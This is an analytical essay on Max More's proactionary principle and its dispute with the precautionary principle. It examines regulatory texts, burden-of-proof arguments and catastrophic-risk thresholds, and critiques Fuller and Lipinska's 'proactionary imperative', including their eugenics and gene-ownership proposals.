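# The Proactionary Principle: Max More's Rule for Judging New Technology and Steve Fuller's Proactionary Imperative

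## The precautionary principle and the Extropian case against it

The proactionary principle is a rule for deciding whether to restrict a new technology. It leaves people free to innovate, and anyone who wants to restrict them must justify the restriction, taking into account what would be lost by imposing it. The philosopher Max More proposed it as a replacement for the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft that the Extropy Institute released for public comment in 2004. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective measures against a possible harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. More objected to it mostly as a way of making regulations, while *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), by Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, treated the two principles as rival worldviews.

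The debate keeps returning to the burden of proof and the cost of restriction. Whoever bears the burden of proof must make the case, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If tests on a new pesticide are inconclusive, for example, it stays off the market when the manufacturer must prove it safe, but can be sold when the regulator must prove it harmful. The cost of restriction is the harm a restriction does, including the benefits people lose because a technology arrives late or never. The economics site Econlib (2007) traced More's whole discussion to opportunity cost, the idea that prevented progress is as much a loss as the damage change causes, even though nobody sees it.

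### Rio, Wingspread and stronger wordings

According to *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002), the principle goes back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s. It entered international agreements on the North Sea in the 1980s. Max More chiefly criticizes two later texts. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. It bars states from citing "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures". A state may still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense.

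The other is a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. The full text is in the convenors' account, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures even if some causal links "are not fully established scientifically". The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. Decisions must be open and democratic and include a review of the alternatives.

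More identifies three ways such formulations differ: whether the harm must be serious or irreversible, whether the measures must be cost-effective, and how far the wording about causes shifts the burden of proof. The table applies his distinctions to the Rio and Wingspread texts and to two harsher wordings he also quotes.

| Formulation | Serious or irreversible harm only? | Cost-effectiveness clause? | Evidence and burden of proof |
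|---|---|---|---|
| Rio (1992) | Yes | Yes | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay; assigns no burden |
| Wingspread (1998) | No | No | Some causal links may remain unproven; the proponent bears the burden |
| Holm and Harris (1999) | Yes | No | Action required even if the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely |
| More's "alternative formulation" (2004) | No | No | No new technology without scientific proof of harmlessness |

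One of the two harsher wordings is a definition published in *Nature* by Søren Holm and John Harris, who were critics of the principle. More gives no source for the other, the "alternative formulation", and Sandin and colleagues could find no authoritative version that demands action without any particular evidence of a hazard. More also leaves the word "fully" out of the Wingspread sentence, which makes it seem to support acting without evidence more than it does. He restored the word when he quoted the statement again in *Perils, Part 2* (2010).

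Sandin and colleagues also distinguish argumentative versions of the principle from prescriptive ones, a difference of kind rather than degree. The Rio text is argumentative because it rules out one argument for inaction without prescribing any action, while the Wingspread statement is prescriptive because it prescribes action. Much of More's case depends on which kind he is attacking.

### Extropianism and the summit of 2004

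More was already the founder of a movement, Extropianism, when he took up the subject. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as an evolving transhumanist philosophy, transhumanism being the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. "Extropy" was his word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Of his seven principles, perpetual progress adds the most to the case against restriction, because if medicine could solve ageing and death, people would suffer and die during every year of delay. Self-direction makes using such medicine a personal choice. Open society adds a liberty to experiment and the claim that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy, which is a reason to place the burden of proof on would-be regulators. The name "Proactionary Principle" also has its source in Extropianism,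 since More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, had already glossed "practical optimism" as "proaction".

The 1998 text still endorses "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and recommends piecemeal social reform, because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. Defenders of precaution apply the same premise to ecosystems, but they disagree with More about whether to distrust the new chemical or the new regulation.

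By 2001 the Extropy Institute was planning what it called a "cultural counter-offensive". Its *Conferences & Summits* names the opponents: the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge; the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who wanted to make longevity research "socially despicable"; and Prince Charles, who objected to genetically engineered food on religious grounds. The immediate provocation was the President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report to the Bush administration on uses of biotechnology other than treating disease.

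The institute answered with the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate led by its president, Natasha Vita-More, from 15 to 29 February 2004. The thirteen keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the gerontologists Aubrey de Grey and Roy Walford, the molecular biologist Lee Silver, and Michael West, who ran the company Advanced Cell Technology. Kurzweil's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004) called technology a "double-edged sword" that brings new dangers along with longer lives. The summit was nevertheless meant to oppose precaution rather than examine whether it works. The Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), issued the day before the summit opened, promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the bioethics report and the precautionary principle. More wrote his draft from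 the keynote statements and the discussion. Besides the medical disputes, he included genetically modified crops, which he thought some countries needed to feed their people.

### More's six objections, and how far they reach

Max More argues that people who apply the precautionary principle assume the worst case, neglect established threats in favour of speculative ones, and treat restrictions as harmless. He also argues that they ignore the benefits of technology, favour nature over humanity, and place the burden of proof on the wrong party. In his view, they depart from the common law, which handles risk in a more balanced way.

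The complaint about the burden of proof depends, more than the others, on a strong version of the principle. As More restated it in *Perils, Part 5* (2010), an activist has only to raise a question about possible harm, and the inventor must then spend money answering it, while nobody holds the activist to account for what is lost through the delay. The complaint doesn't apply to the Rio text, which assigns no burden of proof, but Wingspread does assign one. Defenders reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, that a technology's proponent has to show safety only up to some threshold, never with certainty. They also argue that a firm allowed to sell a product until someone proves it harmful has a reason not to look for harm. *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) reports an Environmental Defense Fund finding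 that 71 per cent of some 3,000 widely produced chemicals lacked even minimal screening data.

That is a good argument for making somebody run the tests, but it does not justify the Wingspread wording, which contains no threshold. Later philosophers sensibly added one. The convenors took the wording to mean that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", and according to their fact sheet, proponents should show that a technology is safe or necessary and that no better alternative exists, so Max More read them correctly.

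The worst-case charge fits maximin, a decision rule that some philosophers have proposed as a precise form of precaution. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the encyclopedia's example, the first option has a payoff of 7 in the more favourable state of the world and 6 in the other, while the second has payoffs of 15 and 5. Under maximin, the first option is better because its worst payoff is 6 rather than 5. Yet if the more favourable state has a probability of 99 per cent, the expected value (each payoff times its probability, added up) is 6.99 for the first option and 14.9 for the second.

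Stephen Gardiner, who defended a maximin version in 2006, therefore confined it to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. This answers More's charge in general, but an Extropian would deny that the cases he cares about most meet the condition about gains, because someone who expects medicine to defeat ageing cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Sandin and colleagues suggest another limit, a cutoff below which regulators ignore a risk. Their example is an imaginary food dye with a one in 10^19 lifetime chance of causing cancer, which a reasonable precautionary rule would allow.

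More's case is stronger when he turns to the harm restriction can do. His best example, in *Perils, Part 2*, is the US Food and Drug Administration. Officials who approve a harmful drug face lawyers, reporters and angry politicians, but those who hold back a good one usually hear nothing, since few people ever learn what they have lost. More quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, who could find no instance of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. The example is also fair to defenders of precaution, because Raffensperger and colleagues cite drug approval as precaution at work. It shows that the agency leans toward caution, but More doesn't give figures for how many patients the delays have harmed or how many bad drugs the same caution kept off the market.

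This objection applies only in part to the Rio version. The term "cost-effective" excludes needlessly expensive measures, but it is usually used to compare ways of reaching a given level of protection. A ban could be the least expensive way to remove a hazard and still deprive people of benefits that far outweigh the harm the hazard did. Principle 15 doesn't mention those lost benefits. More also reports that in 1998 a Brazilian judge's interpretation of the Rio wording led to a ban on transgenic crops, so even a mild text can have drastic results when a court interprets it.

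Defenders of the precautionary principle cite evidence to the contrary. In 1989 Massachusetts passed a law requiring firms to look for alternatives to some 900 industrial chemicals, without obliging them to adopt any. According to Raffensperger and colleagues, toxic emissions fell by more than two-thirds between 1990 and 1995, and industry saved about $15 million. Daniel Steel's 2014 study, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, examined the standard examples of excessive precaution and found that many had led to no regulation at all. When regulation did follow, it was mostly narrow and easy to reverse, like the American warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel also found that late responses to real hazards had often done serious and lasting harm. But More worries that precaution will keep new technologies from existing, which neither the Massachusetts law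 nor the saccharin label did.

More (2006) charged that the precautionary principle favours nature over humanity, but conceded that it does not do so explicitly, only that people use it that way. The Rio Declaration opens by placing human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". His evidence does show that regulators have applied precaution inconsistently. Breeders have long produced new crops by exposing plants to radiation or toxic chemicals and keeping any useful mutations. By the count in *Perils, Part 5*, between one and two thousand such varieties reached the market with almost no regulation, while regulators placed much stricter controls on gene-splicing, a more precise technique. A precautionary rule applied consistently would cover both. The example does not settle whether regulators should relax the rules for gene-splicing or tighten those for the older methods.

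The worry that precaution distracts from known threats applies to every version of the principle, including Rio's, because money and attention spent on an uncertain threat are not available for a known one. But the known threats were once uncertain. Raffensperger and colleagues recall that doctors suspected smoking caused lung cancer long before anyone had proved it, and that smokers who quit on that suspicion were wise to do so.

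That leaves the common law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause, with liability rising as the risk becomes more foreseeable. More likens precaution to an injunction issued without a court. Stephen Gordon, a reader of the life-extension site Fight Aging!, illustrated the contrast with a formula that Judge Learned Hand devised in 1947. He was commenting on the site's *The Proactionary Principle*, a May 2004 post that welcomed the idea. Under the formula, it is reasonable to accept a risk if the burden of a safeguard is greater than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. It would be reasonable to forgo a $20,000 safeguard against a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, for example, because the expected loss is $10,000.

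The formula needs a value for P, which people lack in the cases the precautionary principle addresses. Liability also comes after the injury, and the Wingspread participants had complained that victims then struggle to prove which product hurt them. Liability does not conflict with the Rio Declaration, because Principle 13 calls for states to develop their law on liability and compensation alongside the precautionary approach.

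More falls back on the argument that a version of the principle mild enough to escape his objections is not worth having. He grants in *Perils, Part 2* that declining to wait for certainty is "entirely reasonable", but adds that restrictions have uncertain effects too, so nobody can use the advice to decide whether to restrict a technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise argues in *Precautions & nature* that no reasonable person could object to the weak versions, while the strong ones threaten to forbid both regulation and inaction, since both carry risks. Defenders of the principle disagree about how much the weak versions accomplish. Sandin and colleagues concede that the Rio version amounts to little more than a ban on arguing from ignorance. Steel thinks it has practical force, because regulators have often used missing proof as a reason to wait, and a rule against doing so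 excludes cost-benefit analysis wherever nobody can supply the probabilities.

On the strong half, Steel requires that a precautionary rule never recommend against its own remedy, and that regulators choose the least costly remedy that passes this test. To apply it, regulators have to ask what harm the remedy would do, which is much of what More wanted them to ask. But Steel would still have them act against a serious threat while the evidence is incomplete, whereas More would let the innovator go ahead until someone has made the case for stopping.

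## What More's principle requires, and where its clauses conflict

Max More's alternative is mostly a procedure for decision makers, and he rewrote it several times. In version 1.0, the 2004 public draft, he listed seven factors to weigh. In version 1.2, which he dated 29 July 2005, he announced nine components but listed ten. That November, halfway through writing a book on the subject, he posted a rearranged list of ten to an Extropian mailing list and asked for comments. The table gives the ten components as More published them on his blog in March 2008.

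| Component (2008) | What it asks | History |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guard the Freedom to Innovate | Anyone who proposes to restrict a new technology bears the burden of proof | In every version |
| 2. Use Best Objective Methods | Forecast by explicit, published procedures; use disinterested experts, review panels and a devil's advocate | In 2004, only a call for science over popular perception |
| 3. Be Comprehensive | Compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing; count lost opportunities, the risks of substitutes and indirect effects | Lost opportunities 2004; the full range of options July 2005 |
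| 4. Embrace Input | Consider everyone affected, and hear from them or their legitimate representatives | July 2005 |
| 5. Simplify | Use methods no more complex than the other components require | July 2005 |
| 6. Prioritize and Triage | Put health before the environment (within limits), and immediate, proven and irreversible threats before remote, hypothetical and passing ones; prefer the measure with the highest expected value | Two separate factors until November 2005 |
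| 7. Apply Measures Proportionally | Consider a restriction only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe; allow for people's ability to adapt; keep the restriction narrow | 2004; narrowness added 2008 |
| 8. Respect Diversity in Values | Where feasible, let people make informed trade-offs by their own values | November 2005 |
| 9. Treat Symmetrically | Judge natural and technological risks by the same standard; count the benefits of technology in full | 2004 |
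| 10. Revisit and Refresh | Set a trigger for reviewing the decision | July 2005; latest date added 2008 |

More (2006) thought every major decision should have a devil's advocate, someone the organisation appoints to prepare and present the case against its own proposal.

Some of the rewording changes what the principle requires. In 2004, its duties applied only when somebody proposed a restriction. From July 2005, they also applied to people deciding whether to develop or deploy a technology, although none of the ten components includes a consequence for developers who ignore them. The triage clause was originally a general instruction to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, but since November 2005 it has been one of several criteria for choosing between remedies.

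The two additions of 2008 matter most in practice. The first requires a restriction to be as narrow as it can be while still working, so a regulator may not ban a drug for everyone if keeping it from pregnant women would protect people. The second requires decision makers to hold a review soon enough for "effective and affordable corrective action", whereas earlier versions required only that they wait long enough for conditions to have changed.

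More also wavered over what decision makers should maximise. The 2004 summary favours measures with a high expected value, while the 2005 summary favours those with the highest payoff relative to their costs. These criteria can rank measures differently. A $1 million safeguard that prevents $10 million of damage returns ten times its cost, for a net gain of $9 million. A $100 million safeguard that prevents $300 million of damage returns three times its cost, but the net gain is $200 million. The 2005 and 2008 lists keep "highest expectation value" among the priorities.

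More's chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) condenses the ten components into five "Pro-Actions": be objective and comprehensive, prioritise natural and human risks, embrace diverse input, make response and restitution proportionate, and revisit and revise. It moves the burden of proof into the preamble and replaces expected value with payoff for resources invested. The producer or user responsible for harm must now make restitution swiftly. This requirement gives developers a reason to worry about harm before they launch, which the earlier lists of components did not.

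In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reduced More's principle to five rules of his own: anticipation, continuous assessment, ranking risks (natural ones included), rapid restitution, and redirection rather than prohibition. He leaves out the burden of proof and the test of proportionality, but he is more hostile to bans than More is, because he thinks they only move a technology somewhere else. He would rather redirect it to a better use, for example by moving DDT from crop spraying to protecting households against malaria, though someone would still have to stop the crop spraying.

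### The argument for putting the burden on restrictors

More's stated argument takes a single step: the freedom to innovate is valuable, and "therefore" the burden of proof belongs to those who would restrict it. That doesn't follow as it stands. The freedom to drive is valuable too, and new drivers still have to pass a test. The rest of his writing supplies what is missing, and the full argument runs roughly like this:

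1. Restrictions have costs, including lost benefits.
2. Decision makers tend to overlook those costs.
3. People can usually correct a technology's harms after they appear.
4. So anyone who wants a restriction must prove the case for it.

Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't specify how large the costs are. More's most interesting addition is that a ban also stops people from learning. He praises "learning by acting" in Version 1.0, and argues in the 2013 chapter that halting an activity only preserves the uncertainty about it. This is a better argument against prohibition than against compulsory testing, since people also learn from a trial, and a trial usually does less harm when something goes wrong.

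Premise 2 fits More's example of the US Food and Drug Administration well, but other officials have the opposite bias. According to the *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an innovation's benefits tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and to go to particular people, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and delayed, and to fall on the public. A company that stands to profit will tell officials what a restriction would cost. The article also cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure leads officials to settle doubts about fish stocks optimistically, so fleets overfish despite laws against it. A single burden of proof for every technology might correct a drug agency's bias but worsen a fisheries ministry's.

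The argument depends mostly on premise 3. To support it, More cites humanity's growing ability to adapt to side effects and remedy them. Kelly's stronger reason for putting technologies into use early is that small tests miss the effects that matter most. Early motorists worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but traffic jams, long commutes and accumulated pollution came only once cars were everywhere. By then, however, people had built suburbs that depended on cars.

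David Collingridge described this trap in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He observed that society can control a technology in its early stages but doesn't yet know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Once the harm is apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

The historical record of regulation is better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that regulation of familiar pollutants has tended to lag and then catch up. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone started cleaning them up. The article estimates that respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power killed 23,600 people in the US in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and attributes the fall to tighter controls. More can fairly cite this as evidence that correction works, although people died before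 the controls were tightened.

The article's other examples of success give More less support. Nuclear power and civil aviation are safe largely because engineers built in several layers of protection beforehand. The article also counts catching up as a success only where nature is "sufficiently forgiving", without sudden collapses or irreversible changes.

Wang (2025), in *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks*, also argues against More that later remedies cannot undo irreversible harm. Wang overstates the principle's permissiveness by describing it as a licence to work "without restraint" until a serious enough risk emerges, because More asks for forecasts and outside criticism beforehand. But the objection to premise 3 is sound. A well-timed review is useful only if the harm can still be corrected. The premise therefore supports a presumption in favour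 of technologies whose harms are slow or reversible, but gives little support to a presumption in favour of other technologies.

### Why a full weighing would need a presumption

Component 1's presumption in favor of innovation is hard to reconcile with More's 2006 description of his principle as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". Decision makers who have counted all the drawbacks and benefits, as components 3 and 9 require, can choose the option with the best balance. If they have already counted the lost benefits that officials tend to overlook, adding a presumption to make up for that oversight counts those benefits twice.

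In *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) favour the view that a burden of proof is only a way of giving some outcomes more weight than others. If so, More's burden of proof gives extra weight to the harm that restrictions do. When a restriction delays a cure, that harm is deaths from a natural disease, and component 9 forbids weighing those differently from deaths caused by technology.

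An unequal burden of proof can still be reasonable where one mistake is worse than the other. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because they would rather let some guilty people go than convict the innocent. By this reasoning the burden should depend on the technology, but More assigns it the same way for all of them. Wrongly delaying or wrongly releasing a photo-editing app would do little harm, while either mistake with a vaccine could do much more.

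The best defence of More's presumption is political. Decision makers need a default when the evidence doesn't settle a question, and a liberal can reasonably hold that people who use the force of law against others owe them a justification. Component 8, which lets people make trade-offs by their own values, fits this defence well. The defence works for a patient who volunteers for a risky treatment, but it is much weaker when an innovator's experiment endangers the neighbours, because they never agreed to the risk.

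### Unlikely disasters

The clauses conflict most sharply over harms that are very unlikely but very large. For example, a hypothetical technology would save 1,000 lives a year but might have a lethal flaw. Two years of testing would remove the risk, but 2,000 people whom the technology would have saved would die in that time.

Suppose the flaw has a 1 per cent chance of killing 50,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 50,000, or 500, so testing causes four times as many deaths as it prevents. More's insistence on counting the harm done by restriction gives the right answer here, whereas a regulator who looked only at the danger would wrongly require the test.

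Now suppose that there is a 0.01 per cent chance of 100 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 0.0001 × 100,000,000, or 10,000, so testing would save an expected 8,000 lives on balance. Yet the proportionality clause may forbid the delay, because it lets decision makers consider a restriction only if the harm has "both significant probability and severity", and one chance in 10,000 may not count as significant. A 1 per cent chance is more likely to count, so the clause is more likely to let regulators consider the delay that increases expected deaths than the one that reduces them.

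The clause is flawed because it treats probability separately from severity. Testing breaks even when the probability of disaster equals the lives lost to testing divided by the deaths the disaster would cause. If testing leads to 2,000 deaths, the break-even probability is 4 per cent for a disaster that kills 50,000 and one in 50,000 for a disaster that kills 100 million. No fixed meaning of "significant" fits both. Price, who was writing about AI, proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the general rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

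His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the firm that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, argued that it was too cold to fly, and their managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, the managers gave way, and all seven crew members died. In effect, those who wanted the restriction bore the burden of proof. The case also shows how much depends on whose estimate is used to judge whether a probability is significant. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

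*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) argues against probability thresholds in general, because any particular number is arbitrary and the result depends on how many people the regulator considers together. If each of 10 million people faces an independent one-in-a-million chance of death from a chemical, each town can dismiss the risk as negligible, although somebody will almost certainly die. Assessing all the risks to the whole population over time would avoid this problem, but no real regulator could do it. Martin Smith has since defended a threshold based on how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable, and *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2023) gives three arguments against his version.

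More still has a good reason to want a threshold. Without one, an activist could stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster, which was More's original complaint about precaution. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price grants that the worry is reasonable and answers that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. This answer is sensible, but it replaces the threshold with a judgement about whom to trust.

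### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve precaution for harm that can spread through a whole system and end in ruin, meaning an irrecoverable loss such as human extinction. They leave local and recoverable harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In their view, that analysis is enough for small-scale nuclear power because its accidents stay local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross with wild plants.

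Part of their case is that small risks accumulate. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but a society that accepts it for every new technology runs a total risk of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ after n technologies. That is about 1 per cent after 100 technologies and 63 per cent after 10,000, and it approaches certainty as n grows. They also argue that evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. This is a serious problem for More's preference for "known and proven" threats, since nobody can learn from experience that a technology causes extinction.

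Their further claim, that any chance of ruin, however small, outweighs any finite benefit because ruin would do infinite harm, can also count against restrictions. Restrictions can raise the risk of ruin too, for example by leaving people without a defence against a new pathogen, and if both options have infinite expected harm, comparing those harms can't show which is better. More makes a practical version of this point in his chapter in More and Vita-More, arguing that if some groups are trying to develop superbugs, others had better develop faster ways to identify and defeat them. The argument from repetition also depends on the risk not shrinking. If each technology carried half the risk of the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed one in 5,000.

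But More is in difficulty even if he doesn't accept infinite costs. A disaster that killed 100 million people would leave most of humanity alive, so the invented case arguably belongs to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already favours the test.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons from uncertainty. More writes in his chapter that greater uncertainty weakens the case for major policy changes. Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about a model of the climate or an ecosystem make ruin more likely, and so call for more caution. Both advise against disturbing a system people don't understand, but More is thinking of new regulation, and Taleb and colleagues of new technology. More's advice makes most sense for a technology already in wide use, because banning it would be the large and unpredictable change. It makes less sense before release, when the technology itself would be that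 change.

### More's best reply

The 2008 text contains a good answer. Under Component 6, decision makers should prefer the measure with the highest expected value and put irreversible impacts before temporary ones. Both instructions favour the test in the 100-million case. Component 3 also counts widely distributed and follow-on effects, and a two-year test is about as narrow as an effective restriction could be. More could say that "significant" in the proportionality clause means significant given the severity, so that a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 million deaths easily qualifies. He does write that the exact wording matters less than the ideas.

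This is the most charitable reading, and it makes the principle much more defensible, but the wording doesn't fit it in two places. In Component 6, More tells people to find the highest expected value by prioritizing more certain threats over less certain ones and irreversible impacts over transient ones. An unlikely catastrophe is both uncertain and irreversible, and More doesn't say which priority should take precedence. An Econlib reader commenting as "conchis" suggested adding "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) to the priorities, which would fix the clause by making them tie-breakers between measures of equal expected value.

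The other difficulty is the order of the steps. Component 6 ranks the available remedies, while component 7 determines whether a restriction may be among them. If regulators followed the principle literally, they would have to exclude the compulsory test before anyone worked out its expected value.

The developer could still run the test voluntarily. In 2006 More recommended industry standards, self-regulation and public scorecards as alternatives to legal restriction, and pointed out that terrorists would not submit a nanotechnology weapon to a regulator for approval. That is a fair point about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't apply to an accidental flaw in a product whose maker answers to regulators. A firm facing two years without sales has a strong incentive to skip the test. The restitution that More added in 2013 would not weaken that incentive much, because no firm could pay for 100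 million deaths and its liability is limited to its assets.

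## Fuller and Lipinska's argument that risk-taking defines humanity

In *The Proactionary Imperative*, Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska, from the university's law department, argue that taking calculated risks sets humans apart from other animals. If so, a society that discourages risk not only loses some inventions but also keeps its members from living as humans should. This idea underlies the whole book, which starts with politics, goes on to theology, eugenics and law, and ends with a manifesto. More's principle, by contrast, is a decision rule that anyone can accept without holding a particular view of what human beings are for.

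Fuller credits this idea to More. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) writes that More saw calculated risk-taking as what raised *Homo sapiens* above other creatures and let the species dominate the planet. More's 2005 text makes a more modest claim, that the freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". That could be true even if language, rather than risk-taking, were what distinguished humans.

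Fuller describes humanity as "a seasoned gambler" who keeps raising the stakes, "loses affordably" and picks up clues for the next bet. In an interview with Savirimuthu, in *Our Digital Futures*, he credited our species with an "uncanny ability to beat the odds". Our survival is weaker evidence of this ability than it looks, because any species that can look back on its past bets must have survived them. Humans are also the only animals that buy insurance, and Fuller gives no good reason to treat this caution as a lapse from an essentially gambling nature.

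His condition that losses be bearable rules out any bet that could end in extinction, so even Fuller's gambler should refuse some bets. Fuller replies that refusing to change in a changing world can also lead to extinction. That is a reason to compare the two dangers, but it doesn't justify a presumption in favour of either risk-taking or caution.

### From left and right to up and down

In Project Syndicate's *The Future of Ideological Conflict* (2012), Fuller suggested that attitudes to risk could replace the division between left and right, which dates from the seating plan of the French National Assembly. In a 2014 interview, the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, he described both sides as uneasy alliances, the left of technocrats and communitarians and the right of libertarians and traditionalists. He expects the technocrats and libertarians to unite as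 "up-wingers", who see no fixed limit to what humans can become, and the communitarians and traditionalists to form a "down-wing" that wants people to live within nature's limits. He took the terms from FM-2030, an Iranian futurist who thought humanity should settle other planets if the Earth became too crowded.

Some of Fuller's opponents see a similar divide. The environmental philosopher Rupert Read argues in *Precaution vs Promethean* that the leading forces on both left and right came to share a belief in endless economic growth. But the sociologist Matthew David and Dora Meredith, in their review for a symposium on the book in the journal *Sociology*, doubt that the split is new. They point out that romantic socialists already disagreed with technocratic Fabians in the nineteenth century. Economic growth has often softened the conflict over who gets what, but it has never ended it.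 They think only the abolition of scarcity would do that, for example if everyone could print medicine, food and houses at home. Until then, the libertarians and technocrats among Fuller's up-wingers would still have to agree on taxes, which they rarely do.

The 2012 essay also describes the two attitudes as ways of making decisions. Precautionary policymakers try to prevent the worst outcomes, and proactionary ones try to promote the best opportunities. In *Knowing and acting*, the philosophers Holbrook and Briggle (2013) equate the first approach with maximin and the second with maximax, the rule of choosing the option whose best outcome is best. Maximax ignores probability, as maximin does. It would favour a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives over the certainty of saving 900, although the expected number of lives saved is 10 for the first option and 900 for the second. More would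 reject that choice, because he asked decision makers to look for the highest expected value. Fuller presumably would too, since he speaks of calculated risks, but the aim of promoting the best opportunities doesn't include a method for calculating them.

Fuller is also surprisingly relaxed about miscalculation. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he accepts that people reason badly about probabilities but suggests that their errors may cancel out. His example is the engineering megaproject, whose boosters overestimate the benefits and underestimate the costs. But both errors make a project look better than it is, so they add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a bridge will cost $100 million and bring $80 million of benefits, while its boosters predict a cost of $70 million and benefits of $110 million. Their errors make a $20 million loss look like a $40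 million gain. Fuller is pleased that such projects get finished, but finishing them is good only if they were worth starting.

### Playing God

The theology is meant to explain why humans should want to go up. Fuller takes literally the Abrahamic doctrine that God created humans in his own image. On this view the world is an artefact, which humans can understand and extend because their minds resemble its maker's. *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska* (Scalambrino, 2014), a review of the book, explains Fuller and Lipinska's term for this, "theomimesis", or the imitation of God. Its strong form holds that the human intellect differs from God's only in degree, so humans may take over the work of creation and improve on it, starting with themselves.

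Fuller supports this with a historical argument. He told Savirimuthu that belief in such a God gave people the courage to try to understand the whole universe, against common sense and authority. If they had valued science only for its usefulness, he said, they would have worried about getting their money's worth and avoided losses. Even if he is right about the founders of modern science, this explains why they took risks without showing that the risks were justified. People can also have good reasons to take a risk, such as testing a vaccine, without believing in God.

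Believers needn't agree with Fuller either. David and Meredith describe several ideas of God within Western Christianity, including one who sets the universe going like clockwork and one who lives in nature and punishes humans for neglecting it. Because there are so many, they conclude that none is "imperative". They also call Fuller's version, in which everyone can escape the limits of the body in this life, rather heretical. A Christian environmentalist can read Genesis as an instruction to look after the garden, and Fuller's theology gives that reader little reason to adopt his view instead.

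### Eugenics and genes as capital

Most readers will find *Proactionary Biology*, the chapter on eugenics, the hardest to accept. In it, Fuller and Lipinska defend returning to the eugenics of the British Fabians and American Progressives. They argue that history could have gone otherwise, so people today can return to "paths not taken". Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that these reformers saw the welfare state as a means of human enhancement, before its aim narrowed to stabilising the fortunes of the poor.

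Fuller and Lipinska write, "Yes, this is eugenics", in a passage that Scalambrino quotes, but they reject both the old authoritarian kind and a free market in designer babies. Their alternative treats genes as property. Fuller told Savirimuthu that nature is "simply raw material, capital", and that the law should focus on who owns it and on what terms. The state might begin by owning its population's genome, to keep companies from claiming it first, and then license individuals or groups to use it. Lipinska took the idea of state ownership from Michael Crichton's novel *Next*.

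Fuller and Lipinska call the group version "hedgenetics", after hedge funds, which offset possible losses. People who share a genetic trait would jointly own the rights to it and have a duty to look after it. For example, families with an inherited resistance to a disease could license research on the trait, share the income and press scientists to study questions that matter to the families.

Fuller and Lipinska argue that because companies can already use patents to deprive people of the value of their own genes, the law should let people use patents to keep that value. Without patents, they argue, there is no regulation, and nobody can invoke the law against abuse. They are wrong that regulation requires patents, because a legislature can simply forbid companies to use people's genetic data without permission. Scalambrino also worries that once the law made genes patentable, companies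 might secure the patents before the people who carry the genes did.

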